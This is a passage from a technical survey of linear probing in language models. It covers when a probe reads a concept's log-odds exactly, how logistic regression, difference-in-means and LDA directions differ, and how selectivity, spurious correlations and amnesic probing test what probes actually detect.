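| (−1, 5) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| (−1, −5) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

With a shared difference vector, the female share depends only on λ₁, and the probe β = (1, 0) is exact.

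If the difference vectors are (1, 0) and (2, 0), they are parallel but have different lengths. The measurement theorem applies, but a change of topic can alter the concept's probability without altering the probe's score λ₁, the projection onto (1, 0). At λ₁ = 1, the female share is 0.73 in a text about families and 0.88 in one about royalty. The sign of λ₁ still shows correctly which gender is more likely at every point of the plane, so a probe can be a perfect classifier everywhere and still violate the probing assumption.

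The difference vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) also point in different directions, and even the classification can fail. A researcher who averages them would use (1, 0) as the probe. At λ = (−1, 5), its score is −1, which indicates male, but the female share is 0.82.

In general, the odds of W=1 are an average of the odds exp(λ·δ_i) in the individual pairs, weighted by each pair's share of the base tokens' probability. The log-odds therefore lie between the smallest and largest λ·δ_i. If the difference vectors δ_i are all close to some δ, the log-odds given by the probe β = δ are off by at most the largest |λ·(δ_i − δ)|. This bound doubles when λ doubles, so a probe that is accurate for typical embeddings can become much less accurate after a large edit.

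The same calculation shows that the best probe direction near a particular λ is the average target vector minus the average base vector, with each token weighted by its current probability within its group. A single probe has to use one direction in every context, but the best direction changes with the context. It is close to γ_queen − γ_king where "king" and "queen" have nearly all the probability on the pairs, and close to γ_mother − γ_father in a context about parents.

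### Measuring the failure in real models

In 2026, Park and colleagues checked the assumption on Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. In MetaCLIP-2, λ is the embedding of a caption and each image takes the place of a token. A counterfactual pair could be a picture of blue circles and a picture of blue triangles.

Each concept had two probe vectors. One is the difference in means of the embeddings λ. The other is the difference in means of the expected unembedding vector, which is the average of all unembedding vectors weighted by the model's output probabilities. Both vectors clearly separated the base contexts from the target contexts in a held-out test set.

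The researchers chose contexts for Gemma-3-4B in a way that made them easier to separate. In each context, the three most likely next tokens all come from one group and have a combined probability of at least 0.7, so the output share is at least 0.7 in every target context and at most 0.3 in every base context. No example has log-odds between −0.85 and 0.85. This selection rule also excludes contexts in which a neutral token is likely, such as those that call for a comma. Good separation on this test set is therefore evidence about clear cases only.

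To test the probing assumption, they edited the base contexts in small steps towards the target value, both by adding the probe vector and by dual steering. At each step they recorded the projection onto the probe vector and the concept's actual log-odds, calculated from the model's output. If the assumption held, natural and edited embeddings with the same projection would have the same log-odds. But points on the dual steering paths typically had lower log-odds than natural contexts with the same projection, so the assumption does not strictly hold for these probes.

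A probe whose scores match the natural contexts would overestimate how far an edit to an embedding has changed the concept, so someone relying on it would stop editing too early. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by ending each edit when the actual output share reached 0.9999.

The experiment tested only two probe vectors for each concept, so another vector might be more accurate. But no vector can be exact unless the target vectors are a shifted copy of the base vectors, and it would be surprising if the more than 300 word pairs used for the Gemma concepts met that condition. The comparison also includes no natural contexts with log-odds between −0.85 and 0.85, although every edit from one value to the other has to cross that range. Testing the probes on contexts where both values are plausible would show whether they also give wrong probabilities for ordinary text.

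### Why might training produce such a probe?

Nothing in the softmax formula makes the difference vectors line up, so the fact that they do so even roughly calls for an explanation. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, propose one that starts from how people produce text. In their model, a combination c of hidden concepts, such as topic, tone and language, generates both the context x and the next token y:

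P(x, y) = Σ_c P(x | c) · P(y | c) · P(c).

A reader who sees the context can ask how likely each combination is to lie behind it. This is the posterior probability P(c | x). Liu and colleagues prove that a model trained to predict the next token ends up with embeddings of approximately the form

λ(x) ≈ A·[log P(c₁ | x), log P(c₂ | x), …] + v,

where the list has one entry for every possible combination, and the matrix A and the vector v are the same for all contexts. The embedding therefore contains the log-posteriors of the concepts up to a linear map. The result rests on several assumptions:

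- The model's next-token probabilities equal the true ones. This supposes enough data, a flexible enough model and successful training.
- The differences between unembedding vectors span the whole embedding space (the diversity condition).
- The context and the next token together almost determine c.
- There is a set of tokens, one more than the embedding has coordinates, whose difference vectors span the space and for which P(c | y) is almost the same.
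- Replacing one of these tokens by another barely changes log P(c | x, y).

Liu and colleagues consider these conditions mild. They argue that a single token usually reflects only a few of the many concepts behind a text, so P(c | y) should change little from token to token. This is plausible for many tokens but less so for "he" and "she", which are strong evidence about gender. For Gemma-3-4B, the set would need more than 2,000 tokens that carry almost the same information about the concepts but still have difference vectors in every direction.

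Even if the theorem holds, it does not by itself give an exact probe. The matrix A maps the log-posteriors to the embedding, but a probe must do the reverse. Twelve binary concepts have 4,096 combinations, more than the number of coordinates in a Gemma-3-4B embedding, so in general no matrix can recover all the log-posteriors.

The probability of a single concept is also a sum over all combinations that contain it, and the logarithm of a sum is not a weighted sum of logarithms. This also prevents a probe from being exact when counterfactual pairs have different splits. The problem does not arise if W is independent of the other concepts given the context. Then log P(c | x) is the sum of a term for W and a term for everything else, so subtracting two entries of the list that differ only in W leaves the log-odds of W.

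Liu and colleagues show that a linear classifier can separate the embeddings of two contexts that differ only in W, when each context almost determines its concepts. This explains why probes separate clear cases, but it doesn't establish that a probe's probabilities are right when a context leaves the concept in doubt.

Their evidence is also mostly about separation. In simulations with artificial concepts, linear classifiers became more accurate as the observed data contained more information about the hidden concepts, as the theory predicts. For language models, they used the word pairs for the 27 binary concepts from the 2023 paper by Park and colleagues. For each concept, they computed a difference vector from the representations of the paired words and trained a linear classifier on the same pairs. In models of the LLaMA-2 and Pythia families, each classifier's weights aligned with the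 difference vector for its own concept and much less with those for the other concepts.

Some of this agreement is automatic. If a linear classifier gives every target example a positive score and every base example a negative one, its weight vector must have a positive inner product with the average difference between target and base examples. The low values for different concepts are more informative because they suggest that the concepts have largely separate directions. But neither result tests the predicted form of the embedding or the accuracy of the probabilities.

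### Do all models with the same outputs have the same probes?

Two models can give identical next-token probabilities but have different embeddings, so an exact probe in one model might have no counterpart in the other. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, study when linear properties carry over between such models.

The simplest case is a result that they adapt from Roeder and colleagues. Suppose that two models have the same vocabulary, the same number of coordinates and the same output distribution for every text. Suppose also that one of them meets a diversity condition: its context embeddings span the whole space, and so do the differences between its unembedding vectors. Then an invertible matrix M turns the embeddings λ̃ of one model into the embeddings λ of the other, so that λ = M·λ̃. If β and b give an exact probe for λ, then

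β·λ + b = (Mᵀβ)·λ̃ + b,

and the vector Mᵀβ with the same offset is an exact probe for λ̃. Either both models have an exact probe for the concept or neither does.

Without the diversity condition, this can fail. For example, in a model with three coordinates, all tokens could have the same third unembedding coordinate. The third coordinate of λ then adds the same amount to every logit, so it does not affect the output probabilities. One model could store a perfect label for some property of the text in that coordinate, while another with the same output probabilities stores random numbers there. A probe that relies on this coordinate would predict the property perfectly in the first model but no better than chance in the second.

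Marconato and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of exception. If two models have the same vocabulary and output distribution, an invertible linear map connects the parts of their embeddings that affect the output, even if the embeddings have different numbers of coordinates. The same is true of the unembedding vectors, apart from a constant added to all of them. A linear property that depends only on these parts holds in all such models or in none. The parts that don't affect the output can differ arbitrarily.

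When a concept comes from the output share, whether all pairs have the same split in a given context depends only on the output probabilities. If they have the same split in every context, then λ·(γ_mother − γ_father) equals the concept's log-odds for every text, in every softmax model with that output distribution. No diversity condition is necessary. Marconato and colleagues also prove that, in the part of the space that affects the output, the difference vectors of two pairs are parallel, though possibly unequal in length, if and only if the pairs' log-odds are proportional across all texts. One could therefore look for parallel difference vectors by comparing output probabilities, without access to the model's internal vectors.

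Separately trained models never have exactly the same output distribution, so these theorems describe an ideal case. Marconato and colleagues note that even perfect training would not reach it, because a model with a fixed number of coordinates can represent only some distributions, and because a softmax gives nonzero probability to every sequence, including those that never occur in real text.

The theorems also don't establish whether the answer is "all" or "none" for a given concept. Experiments find parallel vectors in more cases than the theorems guarantee, including when the analysis uses the whole embedding space. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in practice, or that the architecture or training method favours models with this structure.

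### Concepts that no single word expresses

All the exact results for the output share depend on a list of single-token pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that many concepts of practical interest have no such list. For example, "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single token makes it untrue. A pair can also fit several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they also have different first letters and are neighbouring cards in a deck. A longer list of pairs reduces this ambiguity, but it doesn't help with truthfulness, which has no such pairs.

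One way to extend the theory is to let the model answer a question. Marconato and colleagues consider a text s followed by a query q, such as "Is the text written in English?", and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. These two tokens form a single pair, so the log-odds of "yes" are exactly linear in the embedding of the text and question together. A probe, however, normally receives the embedding of the text alone. It can still be exact if adding the question changes the embedding by a fixed linear rule:

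λ(s followed by q) = A_q·λ(s) + a_q for every text s.

Substituting this into the log-odds gives an exact probe on λ(s), with

β = A_qᵀ(γ_yes − γ_no) and b = a_q·(γ_yes − γ_no).

The rule has to hold only for the part of the embedding that affects the choice between "yes" and "no". Marconato and colleagues cite experiments by Hernandez and colleagues in which the hidden layers of language models showed this kind of linearity for some relations.

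A probe of this kind gives the model's answer, which may be wrong. It is exact for every text rather than for every λ, and this matters for editing. The model computes its answer from the text and the question together and does not use the last-layer embedding of the text alone, so moving that embedding along β would raise the probe's score but leave the answer unchanged.

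## How is a probe fitted, and why do different methods give different directions?

A researcher fits a probe by computing a weight vector β and an offset b from labelled embeddings. Any probe for a real model is likely to be only approximate, and Park and colleagues remark that it is unclear what makes an ideal probe or how best to find one. The three usual methods are logistic regression, difference in means and linear discriminant analysis. Park and colleagues also use a difference in means of expected unembedding vectors.

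### Logistic regression

Logistic regression finds the β and b that give the lowest average cross-entropy on the training examples. A program starts from initial values, often zero, and adjusts them in small steps that lower the loss. At each step, each example contributes to the change in β in proportion to its error, σ(score) − W. Examples whose predicted probability is already close to their label therefore have almost no influence, and those near the boundary or on the wrong side of it have the most.

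If a hyperplane separates the training examples perfectly, the loss has no minimum. Suppose the embeddings have one coordinate, the offset is 0, and there are two training examples, one with W=1 at 1 and one with W=0 at −1. With weight β, the average loss is log(1 + exp(−β)), which is 0.31 at β = 1, 0.0067 at β = 5 and 0.000045 at β = 10. A larger β always gives a lower loss, so the weight grows until the fitting program stops.

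Small samples in thousands of dimensions are usually separable, so researchers add a penalty for large weights. The ridge penalty is (ρ/2)·‖β‖², where ‖β‖ is the length of β and ρ sets the strength. In the example, the best weight is 1.63 for ρ = 0.1 and 3.36 for ρ = 0.01. On the same data, the probe therefore gives the point at 1 a probability of 84% with ρ = 0.1 and 97% with ρ = 0.01. A probe's confidence on separable data thus depends partly on the choice of ρ.

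The penalty also changes the direction of β. With a very strong penalty, β stays close to zero, where the gradient of the loss points along the difference in means, and the solution is approximately

β ≈ p(1 − p)·(μ₁ − μ₀)/ρ.

When the data are separable and the penalty shrinks towards zero, the direction of β approaches the maximum-margin direction, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The maximum-margin hyperplane lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes, so they alone determine it. Logistic regression on the same data can therefore give different directions under different penalties.

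Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, choose the penalty by testing it. The name stands for "ridge-adaptive logistic probe", and the procedure for one layer and one concept is as follows:

1. Split the labelled embeddings into training, validation and test sets, with about 64%, 16% and 20% of the examples.
2. Subtract each coordinate's training mean and divide by its training standard deviation. Without this step the penalty would favour coordinates with large values, which need only small weights.
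3. Fit a probe on the training set for each of several values of ρ, and keep the value that gives the highest accuracy on the validation set.
4. Fit the probe again on the training and validation sets together. Multiply ρ by the training set's share of the combined set, so that the penalty keeps the same weight relative to the summed loss.
5. Convert the result back to the original coordinates by dividing each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation and adjusting the offset to match.

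### Difference in means and linear discriminant analysis

The difference in means, μ₁ − μ₀, is fast to compute because it requires only two averages and a subtraction. To classify with it, one can put the boundary halfway between the two means. The result changes little when a few examples are removed, but it doesn't account for how widely the examples scatter around their means.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this scatter with the formula from the Gaussian case, β = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. This direction maximizes the gap between the two classes' average scores relative to the spread of scores within each class. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression approaches the same direction as the number of examples grows.

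Take two equally common Gaussian classes in the plane whose means differ by (1, 0). In both classes each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the covariance between them is 0.8:

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36)·[[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]].

LDA gives β = (1, −0.8)/0.36. The cosine between β and the difference in means is 1/√1.64 ≈ 0.78, so they are about 39° apart.

The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so a probe that used it alone would do no better than chance. It improves accuracy when combined with the first coordinate, because the noise in the two is correlated. When the second coordinate is one unit above its mean, the first is on average 0.8 units above its class mean. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first removes this shared noise and keeps the gap of 1 between the classes. The standard deviation of the score falls from 1 to 0.6. With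 the boundary halfway between the classes, accuracy is Φ(0.5/0.6) = 79.8%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, compared with Φ(0.5/1) = 69.1% for the difference in means.

In a language model, LDA needs an estimate of a covariance matrix with thousands of rows and columns. If there are fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix I:

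β_c = (Σ + c·τ·I)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where τ is the average variance per coordinate. As c grows, the covariance matters less and β_c turns towards the difference in means. In the example τ is 1, and the directions are:

| c | Direction | Cosine to the difference in means | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDA) | (1, −0.8) | 0.78 | 79.8% |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.93 | 75.6% |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 0.997 | 70.2% |
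| very large | (1, 0) | 1 | 69.1% |

Here c = 0 is best because we know the covariance exactly. If we estimated it from a small sample, LDA would also correct for chance correlations in that sample, and a positive c would reduce the resulting error.

### The weights that read a signal and the pattern it leaves

In the example, the weights are (1, −0.8), but the second coordinate's average doesn't depend on W, so its negative weight doesn't mean that it is lower when W=1. Haufe and colleagues warned against this misreading in a 2014 paper on brain imaging. They distinguish a probe's weights, which are used to combine the coordinates to read a signal, from the activation pattern, which describes how the coordinates change with the signal. Good weights also have to cancel correlated noise, so they can be large on a coordinate that carries no signal of its own.

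One can compute the pattern from the weights. As Sadeghi and Becker explain, it is proportional to Σ_total·β, where Σ_total is the covariance matrix of all examples together. Each entry of this vector is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. In the example, the gap between the classes adds 0.25 to the variance of the first coordinate, so

Σ_total·β ∝ [[1.25, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]·(1, −0.8) = (0.61, 0).

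The pattern points along (1, 0), the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker show that an LDA pattern always points along the difference in means when the means and covariances are known exactly.

The two vectors for "cat" in the earlier example with the features "cat" and "happy" differ in the same way. Suppose all four kinds of text are equally common. The texts with a cat have mean (1.5, 0.5) and those without have mean (0.5, 0.5), so the difference in means is (1, 0), the vector that represents the feature. Within each class, the embeddings vary only along (1, 1), depending on whether the text is happy. LDA with a very small c gives (1, −1), which is orthogonal to that direction and reads the feature correctly. The difference in means equals the vector that represents "cat" only because happy texts are equally common with and without a cat. If cat texts were happier on average, the difference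 in means would also include part of the vector for "happy".

Researchers should therefore use the weights to tell whether an embedding has the property, and the pattern to see how embeddings with and without the property differ. Which direction works better for changing the model's output is a separate question.

### The mean difference of expected unembedding vectors

Another way to find a direction at the last layer is to take the difference in means of the expected unembedding vector φ(λ) = Σ_y P(y | λ)·γ_y, where the probabilities P(y | λ) come from the softmax. Park and colleagues call this the dual mean difference and used it as one of their two probe vectors. They call the ordinary difference in means of the embeddings λ the primal mean difference.

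In the toy model with "father", "mother" and "friend", the primal and dual mean differences point in different directions. Suppose there is one base context, λ = (1, −1), and one target context, λ = (1, 3), where "mother" has a probability of 0.88. The primal mean difference is (0, 4). The expected unembedding vector moves from (1.76, 0.11) to (1.11, 0.88), so the dual mean difference is (−0.65, 0.76). The exact probe in this model is (−1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.997 with the dual mean difference but only 0.71 with the primal one.

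The dual mean difference comes so close because nearly all the probability that moves goes from "father" to "mother". This shifts the average unembedding vector along γ_mother − γ_father, which is the exact probe. More generally, if all counterfactual pairs share one difference vector δ, and the base and target contexts have the same off-target distribution, the dual mean difference is a positive multiple of δ. If the target contexts also differ in topic, the direction also includes the topic's effect on the next-token probabilities.

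The dual mean difference also gives every context the same score after any change of embedding coordinates that leaves the model's output unchanged, because it transforms like the unembeddings. The scores are also unchanged for LDA without the added identity matrix, and for logistic regression without a penalty when it has a solution. With the primal mean difference, a change of coordinates can change the scores, and even which of two contexts scores higher. However, the dual method requires a softmax, so it cannot be applied directly to vectors from the middle of a network.

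### Choosing the layer, the token and the test data

A model produces a vector for every token at every layer, and the researcher must choose which to use. Sadeghi and Becker tested probes for three concepts at ten depths in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that a random example with W=1 scores higher than a random example with W=0, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For truthfulness, the best probe's AUROC was 0.82–0.89 an eighth of the way through the network and 0.96–0.97 near the middle. From three eighths of the depth onwards, the AUROC for each model and concept varied by no more than 0.04.

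Depth can matter more for other concepts. On CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, the RAPTOR probes for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model were 69% accurate on average over all layers but 80% at the best layer. A researcher who fits a probe at every layer and reports the highest test accuracy is choosing the layer partly by chance. Gao and colleagues avoid this by choosing the layer on the validation set and then measuring the probe's accuracy on the test set.

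A probe fitted at one token position may not work at another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their main probes to the vector at the last token of each text. When they applied the same direction to every token and kept the highest score, the AUROC fell in all six combinations of model and concept, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. A direction fitted to all tokens might do better. Fitting a new probe to the average of each text's vectors slightly lowered the AUROC for truthfulness and slightly raised it for sentiment, though the gain for sentiment was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They suggest that averaging loses little for sentiment because a review expresses it throughout.

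Test examples also have to be independent of the training examples. TruthfulQA, the dataset that Sadeghi and Becker used for truthfulness, has 817 questions, each with about seven true or false answers. Splitting the answers at random would put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets, and a probe could benefit from having seen the question. Sadeghi and Becker instead split the data by question, using 408 questions to compute the directions and the other 409 for testing.

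### How far apart are the directions in real models?

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared logistic regression with the difference in means in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. For the honesty concept, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asks about it. The model answered each scenario once under an instruction to report truthfully and once under an instruction to deflect. For compassion, it gave compassionate and dismissive answers to 50 emotionally difficult messages. Herbster and colleagues averaged the vectors over the tokens of each answer and computed both directions at every layer. The mean cosines over all layers were:

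| Concept | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.94 | 0.80 |

A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 8°, and 0.80 to 37°, which is nearly as large as the angle in the correlated-Gaussian example. Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower cosine to the greater overlap between honest and dishonest answers in Qwen's embeddings. They argue that the boundary turns away from the difference in means to classify more of the overlapping examples correctly. This explanation fits how logistic regression works, but four combinations of model and concept are too few to establish it.

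Sadeghi and Becker found much larger angles with their family β_c. For truthfulness and sentiment in the three models, probes worked best with c at about 1 to 3 and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference in means reached 0.60 to 0.89. The directions at the LDA end of the family had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means, or angles of 63° to 76°. These directions are still related, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions would have a cosine very close to 0.

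Gemma showed the largest gap in accuracy. Its difference in means had an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, only slightly above chance, while the best β_c reached 0.97 and 0.98. Most of the length of the difference-in-means vector appears to lie along directions that carry little information about the concept.

The two studies are compatible because their methods and texts differ. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions from a formula and did not train logistic probes, and trained probes could end up closer to the difference in means. Herbster and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts under opposite instructions, which probably produces a large gap between the classes and little other variation. The reviews and questions in the other study vary in many ways unrelated to the concept, so a covariance correction has more to remove. A high cosine on one dataset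 is therefore weak evidence that the choice of method won't matter on another.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy for six concepts in six models. They compared RAPTOR with the difference in means and with logistic regression at a fixed penalty of 1 divided by the number of training examples. The results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the layer chosen on validation data, include these:

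| Dataset | Difference in means | Fixed penalty | RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (STSA) | 89.4% | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 87.9% | 92.8% | 93.3% |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 70.2% | 68.3% | 75.9% |

For hate speech, logistic regression with the fixed penalty was less accurate than the difference in means, and tuning the penalty added almost eight percentage points. On an easier dataset, Cities, all three methods were about 99% accurate. Over all 36 combinations of model and dataset, RAPTOR's average accuracy was 86.6%, about four points above the difference in means and three above the fixed penalty. A more complex non-linear method, xRFM, averaged 86.4%, so a linear probe with a well-chosen penalty was no less accurate on average.

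More accurate methods don't necessarily give more stable directions. Gao and colleagues analyse an idealised model in which a fitted direction is the sum of a part along the true direction and a perpendicular part due to noise. If the two parts are equally long, the fitted direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the true one. Two probes fitted with the same method for the same concept, but on independent samples, then have a cosine of only about 0.5, or an angle of about 60°, because their noise points in unrelated directions.

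One test of stability in real models was to remove a random 20% of the labelled data, refit the probe, and repeat this 20 times. The median cosine between the resulting directions, averaged over layers, was 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for the fixed penalty. The difference-in-means direction was more stable than RAPTOR's on average. Any two runs share about 80% of their examples, so probes fitted on entirely separate samples would probably agree less.

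The prompts affect the direction too. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used seven types of prompt to compute differences in means for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For the same behaviour, different prompt types gave clearly different directions that were similarly effective at changing what the model did.

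## Does an accurate probe read the concept or something correlated with it?

A probe can be accurate without reading the concept it was trained to detect. It may have memorised a label for each word or rely on another property that correlates with the concept. Even a probe that does read the concept may be finding information that the model never uses. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need other tests.

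### Memorised labels and control tasks

Testing a probe on new sentences does not always expose memorisation, because the same words recur. Suppose a probe receives the vector for one word at a time and predicts whether the word is a noun. If the vectors for "dog" are similar in every sentence, the probe can learn that "dog" is a noun and label it correctly in new sentences. By Cover's counting theorem, a linear probe in 2,000 dimensions could memorise any labels for 1,500 such words, so its accuracy on them would not show that the model represents nouns as a category.

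Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed selectivity as a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In their real task, a probe assigns one of 45 parts of speech to each word. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the control task.

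The results for ELMo, an older language model, were:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with a weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Non-linear, with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The non-linear probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it could also learn almost any labelling of the words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity.

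A probe can have low selectivity without being too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task of this kind, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task, although other tests had suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper therefore questions the assumption that representations contain nothing that corresponds to random labels. The vectors contain each word's identity, which alone determines its control label.

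Random labels also have to preserve the shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which vectors from a model's written reasoning lead to success when patched into another run. Vectors from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffles the success labels among vectors from the same position, which keeps each position's success rate the same. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the control probes by an average of 0.284 in an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 0.263 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so they were using more than position.

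### Why a probe may use a correlated feature it does not need

If most nurses in a training set are women, a gender probe can become more accurate by using profession as a clue. One might expect the probe to ignore profession if the embedding already showed gender perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it may use profession even then. They make three assumptions:

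- The embedding has separate coordinates for the concept and for the correlated property.
- The concept's coordinates alone separate the two values of the concept perfectly.
- Consider the maximum-margin probe that uses only the concept's coordinates. Among the examples nearest to its boundary, the correlated coordinates also separate the two values.

Under these assumptions, the maximum-margin probe with no offset gives some weight to the correlated coordinates. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same probe on separable data.

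A case with four embeddings shows why. Let the first coordinate depend only on gender and the second only on profession:

| Embedding | W | Distance from the boundary, β = (1, 0) | Distance from the boundary, β = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (3, −1) | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (−3, 1) | 0 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes classify every example correctly, but the nearest examples are 1 unit from the boundary of the gender-only probe and 1.41 units from the boundary of the probe that weights both coordinates equally. The maximum-margin probe is therefore β = (1, 1). Giving profession some weight moves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) away from the boundary. It brings the other two examples closer, but they are still at least 1.41 units away.

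The probe misclassifies a new example such as (1, −2), a woman in a profession that the probe associates with men. Her gender coordinate is positive, but β = (1, 1) gives her a score of 1 − 2 = −1, so the probe classifies her as male.

The difference in means here is (4, 0). It has no profession component because the profession coordinate averages 0 for both genders. If those averages differed, the difference in means would also have a profession component, as with "cat" and "happy".

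To detect the problem, one can test the probe on examples that break the correlation, such as male nurses and female engineers in a dataset where most nurses are women and most engineers are men. Kumar and colleagues compare its accuracy on this minority with that of a clean probe, which they train on examples with only one value of the correlated property. Their spuriousness score is

|1 − (probe's accuracy on the minority) / (clean probe's accuracy on the minority)|.

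If the probe classifies 60% of the minority correctly and the clean probe classifies 90% correctly, the score is 0.33. A score near 0 suggests that the probe does not depend on profession. But calculating it requires labels for profession, so the score cannot reveal a correlated property that nobody has thought of.

### Information that the model does not use

A model can represent a property that its task does not require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both, so their accuracy could not be used to tell which models needed the property for their task.

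*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes removing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four things to check before concluding that a model uses syntax to predict the next word:

1. The model contains syntactic information.
2. Its predictions get worse when a researcher removes this information.
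3. They get worse by more than they do after the removal of the same amount of random information.
4. Adding the syntactic information back brings performance close to its original level.

The removal step usually relies on a probe, so it can also remove whatever correlated feature the probe uses. In the four-point example, removing the direction (1, 1) means subtracting each embedding's projection onto it, which changes the second coordinate from profession to (profession − gender)/2. Suppose a classifier predicts profession from the sign of the second coordinate and ignores gender. Before the removal, it makes the same prediction for two people with a profession coordinate of 1 and gender coordinates of 3 and −3. Afterward, their second coordinates are −1 and 2, so its predictions differ. These new errors could look like evidence that the classifier had been using gender.

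Kumar and colleagues found this effect in trained classifiers. In one experiment, a classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained the classifier only on examples with one value of the concept, so that it would not learn to use negation. They then repeatedly fitted a probe for negation and removed its direction. This still reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation they tested, except when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated. A fall in accuracy after removal therefore does not prove that a model used the concept. If accuracy does not fall, the model may still use the concept in a form that the probe did not find.

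More precise erasure methods reduce the damage to other information. Another approach is to track how the representation develops during training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measure whether the model's next-token loss is sensitive to the directions a probe finds.

Concept Energy is the score for a concept's probe minus the score for a probe trained on a control task. Both scores use the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at some layer, which is the direction in which a small change to the vector raises the loss fastest. A probe's share is the fraction of the gradients' total squared length that lies along its directions, and its score is log₂ of the ratio of that share to the share expected for random directions. For one random direction in 2,000 dimensions, the expected share is 1/2,000,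 or 0.05%. If the concept probe's share is 0.4%, the ratio is 8 and the score is log₂ 8 = 3. If the control probe's share is 0.1%, the ratio is 2 and the score is log₂ 2 = 1, so the Concept Energy is 3 − 1 = 2.

Wang and colleagues compared Concept Energy with probe selectivity for 12 lexical, grammatical and semantic properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in probe selectivity for 11 properties in the 410-million-parameter model and for nine in the 1-billion-parameter model. This would fit a process in which the loss becomes sensitive to a concept before the concept becomes easier to read. But the order depends on how one defines the Concept Energy event. The counts fall to eight and seven if one uses the highest peak instead of the first, and to four in each model if one uses the point at which half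 of the total positive Concept Energy has accumulated.

The same experiments show that a probe's accuracy can stay about the same while the model's output changes. Early in training, a model's predictions resemble the overall frequencies of words. The match was closest at step 256 of 143,000 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one. The predictions then moved away from these frequencies, but a probe could still read a word's frequency from the vectors about as well as before.

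In the smaller model, selectivity for the binary concept of whether the next verb should be singular or plural rose fastest around step 297. The model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose fastest around step 1,414, so the information was becoming readable well before the model's grammar improved most. Wang and colleagues caution that Concept Energy does not show that a model uses a concept either, because it measures the sensitivity of the loss rather than what causes the output.

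### Correctness or the model's own preference?

A probe that predicts whether an answer is correct could do well by reading which answer the model prefers, because a capable model usually gives the correct answer more probability than the wrong ones. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this preference largely organises the directions that researchers find for correctness, social bias and safety.

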